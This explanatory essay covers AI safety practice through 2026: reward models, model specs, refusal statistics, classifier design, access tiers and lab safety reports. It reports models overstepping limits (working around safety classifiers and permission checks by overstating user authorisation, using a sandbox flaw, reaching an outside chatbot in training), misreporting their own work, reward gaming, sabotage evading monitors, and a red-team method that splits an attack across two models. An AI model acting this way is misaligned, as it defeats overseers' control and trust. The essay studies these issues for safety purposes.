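In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learned to give each clip a score r so that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 88 per cent of the time. The robot then practised whatever raised its score. This let people teach something they could recognise but couldn't easily define.

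OpenAI applied the method to language models. In 2022 it found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way. The same training taught models to decline harmful requests and to follow instructions, so developers needed it to make a product worth selling, which helps explain why they adopted it so widely.

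Human judgements are expensive, and people disagree, so developers also wrote down how they wanted their models to behave. In late 2022, Anthropic described a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of principles, and AI judgements replace many of the human ones. Anthropic now trains Claude towards the values in a longer document it calls a constitution. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec.

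In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi describes a version of the spec built around five values, including being faithful to human intent, minimising harm and acting with care. He sees it as a set of rules for action, whereas he sees the constitution as emphasising character. The spec also ranks instructions so that users can override some principles but not others, and in this version OpenAI moved the principle about controlling side effects into the group users can override. That matters more for an agent that can delete files than for a chatbot. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases.

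Danaher's worry about vague rules has proved less serious in ordinary use than it seemed in 2014. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before anyone gives it feedback, so it can usually tell what a rule is for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives some evidence of this. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects when it ran without product instructions, and 0.34 per cent of them in Anthropic's chat product. A system that read its rules literally would probably refuse many more.

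The warning about reward has held up better. In the 2017 research, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between an object and the camera because this looked like grasping to the people judging the clips. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were similarly focused on how an automatic scorer would judge them. The part of the 2012 warning about a machine able to resist correction remains untested, because developers have so far been able to stop a misbehaving model and retrain it.

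### Refusals, classifiers and access tiers

Developers now place several restraints on their most capable models. One is trained into the model itself, which learns to refuse requests it is still able to carry out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

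That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With Sol the figure would be over 99 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. Still, repeated attempts can raise the chance of success, so it helps to watch accounts as well as single requests. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

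Instructions can strengthen refusals too. Without any product instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67 per cent of harmful requests. In the chat product, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, the figure was 99.53 per cent, so the model failed about one-eleventh as often. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

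Classifiers can check a model's inputs and internal activity as well as its outputs. Fable 5.1's classifiers check for hacking in two stages. First, a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and uses little compute, screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A second language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation.

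An example with invented numbers shows the reason for using two stages. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 99 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags about 10,100 requests, fewer than one in a hundred of them harmful. A second, slower classifier then has to read only those requests, about 1 per cent of the traffic. If it confirms 98 of the harmful requests and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the harmless ones, the system blocks about 300 requests, roughly a third of them harmful. About 200 harmless requests are still blocked, many of them from security staff, whose requests look most like an attacker's.

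Access tiers apply different rules to different people. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. OpenAI likewise offers Astra with and without its advanced hacking abilities.

| Product | Who could use it at launch | What it does with hacking requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The public | Blocks risky ones, and on most interfaces passes them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 |
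| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted people and organisations | Will allow more of them once Anthropic's verification programme for security work includes it |
| Claude Security | All of Anthropic's enterprise customers | Uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code and suggest repairs for people to review |
| GPT-6 Astra | The public | Refuses or stops forbidden ones |
| GPT-6 Astra with advanced cyber access | A small group of testers, with more defenders to follow | Allows advanced security work |

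Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1 first, for verified life scientists. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain American organisations could use the model initially.

Passing a request to a weaker model gives the user something close to a stunted system for that request alone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described this arrangement in June, when Anthropic introduced it with Claude Fable 5. The classifiers intervened in all of Anthropic's hacking tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 is no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8. That conclusion depends on the classifiers working. When Anthropic switched them off, the model built a complete attack on an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials.

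Anthropic hired outside testers to look for ways past the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete attack from it alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by combining apparently innocent help from Fable 5.1 with work from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well on their own. Still, any classifier that judges one conversation at a time can miss this kind of attack, because each conversation may look harmless by itself. OpenAI says it has been improving how its safeguards handle context across conversations.

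### Why sell a competent model behind gates

A company could instead leave the dangerous skills out of the public model. The filtering experiments suggest this may be practical for biology. It is much harder for hacking, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. A model without knowledge of flaws would also write poor code, and programming is a large part of what customers pay for.

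Defenders also need models that are good at hacking because attackers may get them elsewhere. If other developers sell or publish such models, a company that stunts its own mostly weakens the people trying to fix their software before attackers exploit it. OpenAI calls helping defenders "a central pillar" of its approach to safety. Its *Safety* news page lists another product for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November.

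Anthropic tries to favour defenders within the public version as well. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form in which most users receive it. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code for their own software, while attackers often don't. This is sensible for a bank's private systems, but it separates the two groups less well when the software is open-source, because anyone can read the code.

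Restrictions on a model's use are easier to adjust than its skills. Anthropic loosened its classifiers between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to block less of the work done for defensive purposes, and it could presumably tighten them again within days, without training a new model. A developer can also use one expensive training run to offer several products with different levels of access.

The disadvantage is that the dangerous skill still exists, so everyone depends on the controls on access, and the model needs much more guarding than a truly stunted one would. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5.1 would have Mythos 5.1 without any of the external safeguards. A customer who passed the vetting and then misused the model would have much of the same power. Anthropic therefore includes security against theft among its protections for models that might help people make biological weapons, and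 it treats Mythos 5.1 as one of these as a precaution.

### How well trained motives hold

Classifiers and access tiers mainly restrain users. When a user's task is legitimate but the model goes too far, the main protection is the model's training. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, says that when models act more autonomously, "we have to be able to trust them more".

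OpenAI's own tests of Astra were encouraging. In one, an automatic reviewer rejected an action Astra proposed, and a badly configured system gave Astra a way to bypass the reviewer, but it never tried to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, in which monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulation of unsanctioned attacks, so good results on a developer's own tests don't guarantee good behaviour in tests run by others.

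GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned October release OpenAI shelved, did worse even on OpenAI's own tests. It was better at finishing difficult tasks, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at telling users what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

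According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", giving up when a task becomes hard. This improvement may be related to the safety concerns. An agent that tries to get past every obstacle will finish more tasks, but some obstacles were put there to stop it. If developers reward finished tasks without noticing which obstacles the agent ignored, they will train it to ignore deliberate restrictions as well as ordinary difficulties.

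These accounts all draw on one *Wall Street Journal* report about OpenAI's internal tests, so they count as a single source, and none includes a failure rate. The finding is still more credible than most self-reported results, because the company gave up a product launch over it.

OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, and on 17 November published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* report mixed results. The GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also easier to trick into giving forbidden help, so OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes the good results harder to interpret.

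Anthropic's findings about Mythos 5.1 are mixed too. The model was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check. During internal use, Anthropic caught it working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. Anthropic says these cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue its own aim. At that rate, ten million responses could include up to a thousand cases. An outside tester also saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, which Anthropic rated low in severity.

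In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from its models' misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". The company says that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that the breaches during hacking tests had made it less certain. That seems reasonable, because the breaches had shown that the company could miss serious misbehaviour for months. The rating is Anthropic's own judgement and doesn't correspond to any stated probability. Before release, METR tested how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, which is a different question from whether its motives are safe.

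### Relying on motives as access grows

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment" while a model is in training, so it keeps the model in a sandbox with no live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. Once employees and customers use the model for real work, it needs wider access, and OpenAI relies more on the model's trained behaviour and on monitoring. This resembles Bostrom's expectation that motives would replace confinement, except that the change happens again with every new model.

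It also means that OpenAI relies most on a model's motives when the model can do the most harm. Monitoring is meant to catch what training misses, and OpenAI now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers let it use tools. If a monitor stops a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the task continues.

In September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot, monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes. A staff member began investigating three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. A wider halt followed and lasted 11 days. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can cut off a research model's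 output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system makes stopping faster once someone has decided to stop, but most of the delay in September may have been in reaching that decision.

More capable models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed when researchers told it to try. In a similar test by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in up to 22 per cent of its attempts to complete a secret side task while being monitored. Both companies were testing what the models could do when asked, and neither reports finding a model that had hidden a long-term plan of its own. But if monitors become less reliable, developers will have to rely more on motives they can't observe directly.

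Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors will work inside the company under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and when they may publish. Their findings will be more useful than another system card if they can choose what to test and publish results that OpenAI dislikes.
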